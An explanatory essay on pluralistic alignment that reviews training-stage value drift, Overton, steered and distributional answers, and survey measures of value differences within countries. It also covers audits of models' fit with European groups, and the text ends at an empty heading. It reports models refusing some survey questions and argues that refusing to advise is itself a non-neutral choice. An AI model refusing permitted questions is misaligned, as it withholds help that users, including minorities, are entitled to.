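# Whose values should an AI system reflect when people within one country disagree?

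## What does it mean for an AI system to reflect someone's values?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system behave in line with human intentions and values, but this definition does not specify whose. Values are what people hold to be good, right or important, as their survey answers, judgements or choices show. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, observes that most alignment research has treated values as uniform, although they differ between societies, between groups within a society, and even within one person. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that serve people with different values, instead of one average set of values. Many of these people live in the same country and use the same chatbot.

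In an imagined country, a woman asks a chatbot whether her elderly mother should move into a care home. There, 70% of people would put the mother's independence first and let her choose for herself, and she may well choose a care home. The other 30% think the family should look after her. Most of this 30% belong to one minority, but some do not, and some members of the minority agree with the 70%. So knowing the daughter's group isn't enough to be certain what she thinks. More facts about the mother's health or the price of the home would not end the disagreement either, since two people could accept all the same facts and still give different advice.

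A chatbot can reflect one of these views without having convictions of its own. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) define a model's values by its answers alone. They ask a model many questions on one topic, estimate the probability that each answer is supportive, opposed or neutral, and take the averages as the model's value on that topic. By this definition, the chatbot reflects the majority's values if its answers to questions like the daughter's mostly favor independence.

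### Where a model's values come from

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) explains that if people online mostly answer a question one way, this training pushes the model to give that answer about as often as they do. If a minority writes little online, the model would therefore rarely give that minority's view on, say, elder care.

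The developer then trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. Bhatia and colleagues trained small open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families this way and tested them during training with 550 value-laden questions. When they trained one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 within the first 9% of the training steps. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a machine-written set of tasks, it hardly became more neutral, and the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. The likely reason is that WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that tended to answer neutrally. A new model can thus pick up an older model's stance without anyone having chosen it.

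Next, the developer pays or invites people, called raters, to choose between the model's responses. These choices form the preference data. A second model, the reward model, learns from these data to score responses, and the developer trains the chatbot to score highly. (Some methods skip the reward model and train on the choices directly.) Where raters disagree, a single score tends to favour the more common view. Raters can only choose among the responses they are shown, so if both responses to the daughter recommend independence, their choice can't teach the model anything about family care. Bhatia and colleagues found a similar problem in standard preference datasets, where the preferred and rejected responses usually took much the same stance. They conclude that preference training rarely changes the values that the example answers have set. "Rarely" slightly understates the effect,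 since support on climate change rose by 0.27 with one of their three training methods. Preference training did reshape the model when they built an artificial dataset in which the two responses clearly differed in values. It is an open question whether example answers and preference training have the same relative influence in the much larger models that companies sell, which are trained on private data.

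Developers also write principles down. Anthropic trains its Claude models with the help of a long document by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), *Claude's Constitution*, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar public document. OpenAI says it has one because greater intelligence does not by itself tell a model how to trade one value against another. Written principles are easier to inspect than a reward model, but a principle that sounds like common ground can still be closer to one side's view. For example, Claude's constitution calls for respecting the user's right to decide matters within her own life. In the care-home case, the user is the daughter, but the life in question is mostly the mother's, and respect for a person's own decisions is already very close to the reason the 70% would give.

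The company that deploys the model in its own product can add instructions. Askell and colleagues think Claude should simply follow, for example, an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, even on request. If a bank gives its assistant that instruction, the daughter will get no advice there.

Last, the answer is likely to depend on the user's own words, as with "Should Mum go into a home?" and "In our family children look after their parents, but I can't cope." *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of three models, gives some evidence from differences between countries. When users wrote in English and named their country, the answers were less individualist than the answers to prompts that named no country, by 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations depending on the model. The prompts without a country stood for American users only, so the figures mix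 the effect of naming a country with the differences between countries. Still, a few words about who is asking can apparently change the advice considerably.

### Why declining to answer is also a choice

The chatbot could decline to advise, replying that this is a family matter. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that inaction favours whichever side is already stronger, though they grant that refusal is clear and keeps the system from pushing a controversial opinion. The daughter still has to decide, and if her doctor, her neighbours and the leaflets in the waiting room mostly take the majority's view, the chatbot's silence leaves that view dominant. Refusal can also withhold something that a minority in particular needs, such as information about its rights.

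An AI system that answers only part of a question can still seem to favor one view. Fisher and colleagues describe a user who asks how much of a budget should go to schools and is told only how much goes to them now. She may well take that as an endorsement of the current amount. A chatbot that told the daughter only how many people of her mother's age live in care homes would run the same risk.

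*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) is more lenient. It allows that refusing to answer such a question may be a valid form of neutrality, but holds that any answer takes some view. The two positions are compatible, because a refusal can be neutral in its content without being neutral in its consequences.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) also argues that when a model's rules forbid it to comply with a request, the organisation that set the rules, not the machine, is imposing other people's values on the user. Whether this amounts to coercion, according to the paper, depends on background conditions, which presumably include whether the daughter can easily turn to another chatbot. This doesn't make every refusal wrong, but it does mean that a refusal needs a justification as much as an answer does.

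### What people value, whose values count, and who decides

Much confusion in this area comes from running together a question of fact, a question of morality and a question of authority.

What do people in fact value? In the imagined country a good survey settles this, and the answer is 70% and 30%.

The survey cannot settle whose values should count, or how much. One might hold that the 70% should determine the chatbot's answer for everyone, that a minority is entitled to advice that reflects its own values, or that the mother's interests outweigh both opinions. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms in the past, so a view can be common, or even win a fair vote, and still be unjust.

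At present, developers mostly decide which values an AI system reflects. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the laboratories write the policies to which they align their models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried public deliberation without fully building the results into their models. Even if a company's staff thought hard about elder care and reached the right answer, a citizen could accept that answer and still question their right to decide. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls this the question of legitimacy, which concerns by what right someone sets a system's objectives and whether the people who live under the system accept that authority as justified.

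An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A person may believe that family care is morally better, know that most people in her country disagree, and deny that any company should press either view on users. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, emphasizes the question of authority. He argues that the main task is to find principles that people widely consider fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. This approach is attractive when people disagree about morality, but they may also disagree about what is fair, and Gabriel himself asks who should have a say in choosing the principles and how.

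### Three ways to reflect values that differ

Suppose the developer wants the chatbot to treat both views in the imagined country fairly. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues define three ways it could do this.

An **Overton answer** is a single answer that sets out the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The developer may add limits, for example for safety. The daughter would read that many people would ask her mother what she wants and do that, even if that is the care home. She would also read that many others think a family owes its parents care, and would first try to have her mother live with a relative,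 perhaps with paid help. The answer might also describe what each choice would demand of the two women.

The family view has 30% support, so it is plainly inside the window. At 3%, the case would be much less clear, and somebody would have to decide where the window ends. If the window is too wide, the answer gives weak views the same standing as strong ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, which helps, although hearing that 70% think one way may itself influence the daughter.

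A **steered answer** speaks from one specified perspective. If the daughter asks for advice in keeping with her family's tradition of caring for parents at home, the chatbot starts from that tradition and helps her work out which relative has room, who will cover the nights, and what will happen when her mother needs nursing. If she asks for advice that puts her mother's independence first, it starts with how to find out what her mother wants. A steered answer should represent the chosen perspective faithfully. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, that a change in the answer doesn't establish this, because a model may react to the name of a group with a stereotype. Someone must also decide which perspectives the chatbot can adopt, since few people would want it to adopt every one.

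A **distributional match** means that the model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population gives it. In symbols, for a question *x* and each possible answer *y*,

P_model(*y* | *x*) ≈ P_people(*y* | *x*).

If a chatbot's answers matched the split of opinion in the country, about seventy of every hundred daughters who asked would hear only that their mother's independence comes first, and about thirty would hear only that the family should care for her. A common measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's share of the chatbot's responses and its share of public opinion. A chatbot that gave everyone the most popular answer, independence, would still score ½(|1 − 0.7| + |0 − 0.3|) = 0.3, where 0 is a perfect match.

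The suitable form depends on the job, and Sorensen and colleagues do not claim that every form is desirable everywhere. For a chatbot that gives advice, an Overton answer is a sensible default, and a steered answer is sensible when the user asks for one. The default is fairly close to current practice. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that longer chatbot answers already tend to include a few perspectives. A distributional match would serve the daughter badly, because if she and her sister each asked the chatbot the question, they would get opposite advice 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) for reasons unrelated to their mother.

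A content filter, by contrast, must either remove a post or leave it up, so it cannot give an Overton answer. If several people on a forum for carers post the same claim, that people who put their parents in homes have abandoned them, it would be absurd to remove some of the posts at random in proportion to public opinion. The filter can instead apply one stated standard, such as that of the forum's own members, which makes it a case for steering. The distributional match is the right aim for a survey simulator, a model that researchers use to try out a questionnaire before putting it to real people. A balanced essay on elder care would be useless to these researchers, who need the randomness that would be unfair to the daughter.

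Each form leaves the developer a choice: who decides what is reasonable, which perspective the model is steered to, or which population it matches. Choosing the whole country as the population can hide large errors about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the national rate of 50%, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

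Researchers have studied value differences between countries more than differences within them, but the gap is no longer wide. Wu and Bodhwani sorted the works in their survey by form and by the people whose views served as the standard, counting a work more than once if it tested several combinations. The standard was a country or region in 17 cases and a group defined by traits such as age, gender or religion in 14. Such groups were more common than countries or regions for steered answers (nine cases to seven) but less common for distributional matches (five to ten). Wu and Bodhwani found no cases of either kind for Overton answers, so no work that met their criteria had checked whether an answer like the one the daughter might receive covers the views that members of a particular minority consider reasonable.

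## How far do values differ between groups within one country?

In the imagined country, most of the people who favour family care belong to one minority. A developer might therefore want the chatbot to find out which group the daughter belongs to. Surveys can show, at least roughly, how much that would reveal about her values in a real country. For about fifty years, interviewers have asked people hundreds of questions about religion, family, work, politics and trust, and recorded their ethnicity, gender, income and other characteristics. Groups differ on a great many of these questions, but two members of the same group disagree almost as often as any two citizens do.

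### Measuring the difference

A common measure comes from population genetics, where its name is the fixation index, or F_ST. It starts from the chance that two people picked at random from the whole country give different answers to a question. This is the total heterogeneity. If a share *p* of people say yes and the rest say no, it equals 2*p*(1 − *p*). The next step is to work out the same chance for two people picked from the same group, for each group in turn, and to average the results, giving larger groups more weight. Then

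between-group share = (total heterogeneity − average heterogeneity within groups) ÷ total heterogeneity.

The share is 0 when every group's answers split exactly the same way as the whole country's. On a yes/no question, it is 1 when knowing a person's group is enough to predict her answer with certainty.

If a country consists of two groups of equal size, and 60% of the first and 50% of the second say yes to a question, then 55% of the country says yes. The total heterogeneity is 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495. The heterogeneity within the groups is 0.48 and 0.50, which average 0.49. The between-group share is therefore (0.495 − 0.49) ÷ 0.495, or about 1%.

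Now suppose that only 40% of the second group say yes. The total heterogeneity is 0.5 and the heterogeneity within each group is 0.48, so the between-group share is only 4%, even though the modal (most common) answer is now yes in one group and no in the other. The share is small because it grows with the square of the gap between the groups. When the country as a whole is evenly split between yes and no, a gap of 10 points between two equal groups gives a share of 1%, 20 points gives 4%, and 50 points (75% against 25%) gives only 25%.

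So the between-group share is a good guide to how well a person's group predicts her answer, but not to whether the groups would vote the same way.

### Ethnic groups in 76 countries

Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015), in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, applied this measure to ethnic groups around the world. They used answers to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart from 1981 to 2008, and grouped people by ethnicity or by the language they spoke at home, whichever better fitted the standard classifications for their country.

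The researchers first tested, for each question in each country, whether a person's ethnic group helps to predict their answer after allowing for age, sex, education and income. If ethnicity had no bearing on values, about 5% of the tests would come out positive by chance, but 43% did. The figure was 67% in South Asia, 63% in East and Southeast Asia, 62% in sub-Saharan Africa, 51% in the United States and Canada, 31% in Western and Southern Europe and 17% in Latin America. The Latin American figure may be low because people of different races there mostly share a language and a religion. Results also vary widely within a continent. In a separate survey of 20 African countries, ethnicity helped to predict the answers to 91% of questions in Nigeria and 20% in Cape Verde.

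Yet the between-group share was 1.2% on average. The two results are compatible because even small differences can be statistically significant in a large sample. About 1,500 people answered the typical question in the typical country. If they formed two equal groups, a gap of 10 points would be nearly four times its standard error, but the between-group share would be only 1%. Two random people in the same country gave different answers to a random question about 53% of the time. For two people from the same ethnic group, the figure would be roughly 52%.

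The share was similar across topics, at 1.2% for questions about the family, 1.4% for religion and morals and 1.7% for national identity. The same questions can reveal larger differences. When Desmet and colleagues treated whole countries as the groups, the share was 7.4%, about six times the average of 1.2% between ethnic groups. India had the largest share between ethnic groups, 5.9%, still below the figure for countries. If a country were evenly split on a question and had two groups of equal size, a share of 5.9% would mean a gap of about 24 percentage points between the groups, and a share of 1.2% would mean a gap of about 11.

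The measure can understate the difference between groups when a question has more than two answers. Suppose half of one group choose *a* and half choose *b*, while half of the other group choose *c* and half choose *d*. The groups have no answer in common, but the share is only 33%, because each group is divided internally. Desmet and colleagues therefore computed a second index without this flaw, based on how far each group's answers depart from the country's. The two indices ranked countries almost identically (a correlation of 0.98), so the flaw seems to matter little in practice.

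Only 7.4% of the variation in the world's answers lies between countries, and the rest lies within them. Desmet and colleagues point out that the psychologists Fischer and Schwartz had reached a similar result with surveys of values. It still seems reasonable to talk about national cultures, because a culture belongs to a population rather than a person. Individual quirks largely cancel out in a sample of 1,500, and the national averages that remain can differ quite clearly. But those averages only help someone who has to deal with a population as a whole, such as a legislator. Knowing a person's nationality gives little help in guessing what that person thinks, and knowing their ethnic group helps even less on average.

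The imagined country is far more divided in this respect than most real ones. Suppose its minority is a quarter of the population. For the minority to supply most of the support for family care, something like 66% of the minority and 18% of the majority would have to favour it, which gives a between-group share of 21%. With a more typical share, about 1.3%, the figures would be 39% and 27%. Support would still be 30% overall and clearly higher in the minority. But about two thirds of supporters would belong to the majority, and a chatbot that assumed a daughter from the minority wanted family care would be wrong 61% of the time.

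A difference between groups that is nearly useless for guessing one person's opinion may still matter a good deal for how the groups get along. Desmet and colleagues also compared countries' records of civil war from 1945 to 1999, and found that the overlap between ethnicity and values predicted conflict. A country one standard deviation higher on this overlap was about 2.2 percentage points more likely to be in a civil war in a given year, against a baseline of 14.2%. Ethnic diversity alone did not predict conflict, and countries where people disagreed more overall had, if anything, less of it. Most of the surveys came after the wars, so some of the effect could come from wars driving the groups' values apart. The result held when the researchers kept only the questions on which the amount of disagreement had changed little between surveys, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't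 rule it out.

### Eleven divisions in the United States

Ethnicity is only one way to divide a country. In *The Cultural Divide*, Desmet and Wacziarg (2018) examined eleven, using 76 questions asked regularly between 1972 and 2016 in the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults. For each division, the table gives the between-group share, as a percentage of all variation in the answers, at the start of that period, near the low point in the late 1990s, and at the end. The figures come from Desmet and Wacziarg, and the last row gives simple means of the eleven.

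| Division | 1972–73 | 1996–98 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Political party | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Education | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Family income | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Ethnic origin | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Work status | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Age | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Race | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Region | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| City or country | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Gender | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
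| Average | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

No single trait accounted for as much as 3% of the variation in Americans' answers in 2016, and all eleven together accounted for 15%. Someone who knew an American's religion, party, education, income, race, region and the other traits would still know little about how that person would answer a given question.

Contrary to some popular beliefs, the regions of the United States have grown more alike since the early 1970s, as have the old and the young, and the cities and the countryside. In 1972, for example, 80% of people in places with more than a million inhabitants would have let an atheist give a speech against religion in their community, but only 58% of people in places with fewer than 10,000. By 2016 the figures were 80% and 78%.

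Party is the main exception, as its share was about 1.0% around 1990 and more than doubled by 2016. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's values changed, because people can choose their party, unlike their age, and the parties move apart if conservative Democrats become Republicans.

Gender has the smallest share throughout. This is an average over all ages and 76 questions, so the gender gap could be wider among young people or on particular topics.

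### Guessing a person's group from her attitudes

Bertrand and Kamenica (2020), in *Coming apart?*, asked how much a person's answers reveal about her group, rather than the reverse. Using 83 questions from the General Social Survey, they trained a combination of machine-learning methods on 70% of the respondents and had it guess which of two groups each of the remaining 30% belonged to. The two groups were always equal in size, so random guessing would be right half the time.

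In 2016, guesses about which group a person belonged to were right 81% of the time for liberals against conservatives, 77% for the richest quarter of households against the poorest, 75% for white against non-white people, 72% for people with more education against those with less, and 69% for men against women. Only the figure for political ideology had risen steeply since 1976, when it was 69%, even though the researchers left out the questions about party and voting. The figure for race had fallen from 80% to 75%, and the figure for gender from 73% to 69%.

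At first, this seems to conflict with the finding that differences between racial groups account for around 1% of the variation in answers. Both results come from the same survey of the same population, yet a computer can use a person's answers to guess their race correctly three times out of four.

The explanation is that small differences add up over many questions. If 55.5% of one group and 44.5% of another answered yes to each of 83 yes/no questions, the between-group share would be 1.2% on every question, and a guess from a single answer would be right only 55.5% of the time. But if the answers were independent of one another within each group, guessing that people with more yeses than noes belong to the first group, and everyone else to the second, would be right about 84% of the time. Real answers are not independent (a person who distrusts one institution tends to distrust others),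 so real guesses are less accurate. Bertrand and Kamenica say the main difference between their approach and that of Desmet and Wacziarg, who treat each question separately, is how they handle such correlations.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Interviewers often asked only two thirds of respondents a given question, and the researchers filled each gap with an answer drawn from the person's own group. This may make the groups look somewhat easier to tell apart than they are. The researchers also had only 228 people per year for the comparison by race.

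An overall figure can also hide opposite trends. The accuracy of guesses about race based only on views on law enforcement rose from 62% in 1976 to 70% in 2016. When the guesses were based on views on government spending, accuracy fell from 74% to 57%, which is not much better than a coin toss. Men and women became harder to tell apart by their views on life and trust (from 69% to 60%), but slightly easier by their views on marriage, sex and abortion (from 58% to 61%). Whether white and non-white Americans are growing apart therefore depends on the topic, and a chatbot receives questions on all of these topics.

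For an AI system, it matters most whether it is guessing a user's group from her opinions or her opinions from her group. A system that has seen dozens of her opinions could probably infer her group fairly well, but it would hardly need to, since it would already have the opinions. If it knows only her group, it can guess her opinions much less reliably, as the between-group shares show.

### Sorting people by their values

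Gender, race and region divide people's values poorly. *Endogenous Partitions* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2023) instead grouped people by their answers to survey questions. It used about 200 questions per country from 81 countries and condensed them into a smaller number of dimensions, each combining questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. An algorithm then divided each country's respondents into two groups, so that each person was closer to the average position of their own group than to that of the other. Of all such divisions, the researchers looked for the one with the least disagreement within the groups, measured as the squared distance between people's positions.

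In the most recent round of surveys, this division reduced disagreement within groups by 41.5% on average. Dividing people by religion reduced it by 13.4%, by party 9.0%, by ethnicity 3.4% and by gender 1.3%. UCLA Anderson Review's *Cultural Polarization Isn’t New — But Its Alignment With Political Divisions Is*, a summary of the research, adds 4.4% for income. These reductions are a version of the between-group share, but they tend to be larger than the earlier shares. One likely reason is that combining many questions removes some of the noise in single answers, which otherwise counts as disagreement within groups. If so, the earlier figure of 1.2% for ethnicity somewhat understates how much ethnic groups differ in their settled values.

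The 41.5% is best understood as a ceiling, the most that any division into two groups could reduce disagreement. Gender and ethnicity fall far below it, and religion achieves about a third of it. Even at the ceiling, well over half of the disagreement remains inside the groups, so a developer who built one chatbot for each group would still leave many users with a poor match. The figure doesn't show that every country consists of two camps, because the algorithm will find a best division in any population. If people's views lay along a single line in a bell curve, with most people in the middle and no camps, cutting the curve at its midpoint would reduce disagreement by 64%.

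In the United States, the two groups differ most on religion, followed by trust in other people and participation in civic life. The same two dimensions came first in 1981. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the American groups were more than twice as far apart as the world average on abortion, homosexuality, trust and the importance of religion, although the overall reduction in disagreement was ordinary.

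That reduction has stayed near 40% for four decades, so by this measure Americans have not moved further apart in their values, though their parties have. Differences between the parties accounted for less than 5% of all disagreement before 2000, about 10% by the mid-2000s and around 15% in the last decade. By 2017 the average Republican voter had exactly the same position as the average member of one of the two values-based groups. *Latent Polarization* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2025), the newest version of this research, again reports a deep division that has been fairly stable for forty years, with the parties becoming steadily more aligned with it. The stability may depend on the questions, since the World Values Survey covers much besides current politics, and a survey limited to disputed policies could well show a different trend.

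An American's party is a better clue to her values than it was in 1990, and a better one than her race or gender. It is still a weak clue, because 85% of the disagreement over values is among people who support the same party and 15% is between Democrats and Republicans.

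## Whose values do current models express by default?

When the daughter asks about a care home without hinting at her background, the chatbot's answer will still be closer to some people's views than to others'. A model's answers can be closer on average to one group's views than to another's, even though members of each group disagree too much for any single answer to suit everyone in one and nobody in the other. Researchers usually measure this closeness by giving models multiple-choice questions from public surveys and comparing their answers with people's.

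### The first comparison with American groups

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 questions from polls by the Pew Research Center. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers could measure how likely each model was to choose each answer. They compared these probabilities with the share of people who chose each answer in 60 groups of Americans, each defined by a shared trait such as age band, income level, religion or party.

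For a question with *N* options in order, their alignment score is

alignment = 1 − (distance between the two distributions) ÷ (*N* − 1),

averaged over all questions. The distance is the least amount of shifting, in steps along the scale, that would turn one distribution into the other. Suppose half of a group picks the first of four options and half the second, while the model always picks the first. Half of the model's answers would have to shift by one step out of a possible three, so the score is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.83.

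The models' answers differed from those of the groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Models that had only learned to predict text came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The models that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback came closest to liberal, educated and well-off people, although some of these models gave rather conservative answers on religion. The models represented people over 65 and widowed people poorly. The newest OpenAI model also put nearly all its probability on a single answer. For example, it gave more than 99% probability to approval of Joe Biden. Such a model can give a group's most common answer and still misrepresent the group, because it leaves out the members who disagree.

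Those models are long out of date, and most later work focused on countries. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies that gave models standard questionnaires. Nine used the World Values Survey, and 22 required the model to answer by choosing an option or giving a number. Some added persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a person with stated traits, but these test imitation rather than the values a model expresses by default.

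### Ten models and 50,116 Europeans

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, studied groups within countries. They selected 47 questions on values and opinions from the European Social Survey of 2023–24, which had 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. Some questions ask about trust, climate change, women's rights or same-sex couples, and 21 describe a person (such as "It is important to her/him to be rich") and ask how similar the respondent is. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, all on sale in the first half of 2026.

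The researchers put each question to each model 20 times, in English, and took the most frequent answer. They then compared it with every respondent's answer:

score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ *R*,

where *R* is the number of options. If a respondent picks 2 on a five-option question and the model picks 4, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A person's alignment score is the average over all questions, and a group's is the average over its members. Unlike Santurkar and colleagues, who compared two distributions, this method gives the model one fixed answer per question, so it cannot score perfectly with any group that disagrees internally.

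The main analysis left out eight questions that at least one model refused to answer in all 20 attempts. Most were about controversial topics or particular institutions. One asked where respondents stood between left and right, and another asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Groups may well differ more on such questions than on the rest, and leaving them out would then make the gaps look smaller.

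The table gives the main gaps that Wightman and colleagues found, averaged over the ten models. The last column converts each gap into steps on a five-option question, where one step equals 0.2.

| Comparison | Gap in alignment score | Steps per question |
|---|---|---|
| Women above men | 0.0095 | 0.05 |
| People outside the ethnic majority, below average | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| People on farms or in the countryside, above average | 0.0145 | 0.07 |
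| Muslims below average | 0.035 | 0.18 |
| Financially most comfortable households above least comfortable | 0.0385 | 0.19 |
| Protestants above Muslims and Eastern Orthodox | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| Sweden above Bulgaria | 0.0896 | 0.45 |

Alignment also rises with education, with a noticeable jump from master's degrees to doctorates. It is higher for people who have white-collar jobs and for those interested in politics, and lower for the unemployed and the more religious. The youngest and oldest respondents score below average overall, but this depends heavily on the model.

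People on farms or in the countryside had the highest scores of any residence group, although one would expect models that favour the educated and well-off to favour city dwellers too. Wightman and colleagues don't explain this. It may be partly because the averages pool all 30 countries, and rural people are more common in some countries than in others.

Some of the 0.051 gap between religious groups may also be a gap between countries. Scandinavians, many of whom are Protestant, are among the people the models match best, while Bulgaria, where most believers are Orthodox, comes last. The gap between Protestants and Muslims who live in the same city may therefore not be the same size.

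Wightman and colleagues suggest that some of the religious gap comes from the questions on gender equality and same-sex couples. Most models refuse to answer these or answer in favour of equal rights, which puts them further from respondents with traditional views. The same questions could explain the difference between men and women. A low score therefore shows that a group disagrees with the model, but whether the model should move closer to that group's views is a moral question.

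### Are these gaps large or small?

The gaps between groups look tiny on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions with five options, the gap between men and women is equivalent to a one-step difference on about one question in twenty, and the largest religious gap to a one-step difference on one question in four. But the gaps are fairly consistent. Women scored higher than men with nine of the ten models, and the groups scoring above and below average were broadly similar across models. A separate comparison of 21 models with 15,000 people also found that models differ from one another less than people do.

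Small gaps do not show that the models are neutral, because groups seldom differ enough to allow a large one. When the between-group share of variation is typical of ethnic groups, two groups of equal size differ by only about 11 percentage points on an evenly split yes/no question, so a model that sided with one group on every question would show a gap of 0.11. The comparison is rough because the European survey uses longer scales and different groups, but a gap of 0.04 or 0.05 is a fair part of what such a model would show.

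The scores for whole models are harder to interpret. Their averages over all respondents ran from 0.581 to 0.745, a wider range than any gap in the table. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, but this doesn't show that it best reflects European values, because a model can score well by always choosing the middle option. If people spread evenly over five options, the middle one is 1.2 steps from the average respondent and scores 0.76, while the first option is 2 steps away and scores 0.60. Wightman and colleagues note a tendency towards middle answers in all three of the top-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7, Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.6. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as substitutes for survey respondents, also found that model answers cluster near the centre where people agree or disagree strongly.

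Midpoint answers could also distort the gaps between groups, since a model without opinions would appear closer to any group whose members tend to give moderate answers. Wightman and colleagues checked this by scoring an imaginary model that always picks the middle. Its pattern of scores could not explain their main results, though midpoint answers may contribute to the gaps for some groups. They also randomly redrew the models' answers from the 20 runs thousands of times. The differences between groups changed much less than the overall scores did, so they deserve more confidence than any model's overall score.

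### Country and personal traits

The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria, about 0.09, is wider than the gap between groups that differ on any one personal trait. To test whether differences in education, religion and other traits explained this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents so that all countries had roughly the same mix of traits. The differences between countries hardly shrank. With Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

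They then tried to predict each person's alignment score. Country alone explained 15% to 22% of the variation for most models, with a low of 7.3% for Mistral Large and a high of 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Fifteen personal traits, such as gender and time spent online, together explained about as much or less. Country and traits combined explained 28% to 43%.

These shares are much higher than the 7.4% of variation in survey answers that lies between countries, for two reasons. An alignment score averages dozens of answers, so individual quirks in those answers partly cancel out. The score also measures how close a person's answers are to a model's, not what the person's values are. If a model picks 3 on a five-option question, people who answered 1 and 5 both score 0.6, although they chose opposite ends of the scale. Still, well over half of the variation in alignment is among people who share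 a country and all fifteen traits.

How much country matters relative to personal traits depends on the questions. When Wightman and colleagues kept only the 21 descriptions of a person, which come from a questionnaire on basic values such as security, tradition and independence, country explained far less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, both in absolute terms and relative to personal traits. For Claude Opus 4.6, country still explained much more than the traits did. A likely reason for the change is that the other questions concern live political issues, such as European unification or adoption by same-sex couples, on which a country's politics and media shape opinion. Two people may both think tradition is important and still vote differently on adoption. A developer's conclusion about how much nationality matters might therefore depend on whether they test abstract values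 or policy views.

### When the question comes in another language

All the European results come from English prompts, but many people in one country use a chatbot in another language. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested whether the language changes what a model treats as neutral. They had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. On each topic in each language, every model wrote ten passages supporting a position, ten opposing it and ten neutral ones, about 74,000 in all. They trained a small program to distinguish the supporting passages from the opposing ones, then used it to place each neutral passage on a scale from −1 to +1. The average score of the neutral passages is the model's neutral point for that topic and language.

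Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point, topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. No language shifted the neutral point in the same direction on every topic. The effect of language was strongest on democracy and gender and weakest on renewable energy. The pattern was similar across models, so the average of ten predicted the eleventh fairly well (a correlation of 0.61).

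The word "systematic" matters here because 88% of the variation came from differences between prompts in the same language on the same topic. Replacing "about" with a near-synonym such as "regarding" moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for a change of language and 0.085 for a change of model. These are averages over many passages, so a single reply shows little about these effects. The prompts were translations of the same short phrases, so some of the language effect could come from the translators' choice of words, but to explain all of it, that choice would have to matter considerably more than a synonym does.

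Linguistic minorities may get articles with a different slant from those their neighbours get. Suppose two neighbours in Germany ask the same model for a neutral article on gender equality, one in German and the other in Turkish. On average, the two articles would probably differ in how far they favour gender equality. The Turkish article would not necessarily be closer to the views of Turkish speakers, because Amayuelas and colleagues tested whether the differences between languages followed cultural values and found no match beyond chance. Switching to another company's model would not help much, because the models share the pattern. People who read only the minority language also cannot compare the two versions, as a bilingual neighbour could. Amayuelas and colleagues make a similar point about speakers of languages with less training data, but they did not study any minority within a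 country, and they asked for texts such as news articles and editorials, not personal advice.

Some imbalances appeared in all the models. A judge model compared how helpfully each model argued for and against the same position, and rated 14.5% of the pairs lopsided. Most of the lopsided pairs were about gender, immigration and climate change, and the side in favour of the policy got better treatment 11.5 times as often as the side against. Two other judge models gave a lower overall rate but found the same topics and direction. At least on gender, the imbalance is what one would expect from models that support equality measures in surveys.

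### Do survey answers predict conversation?

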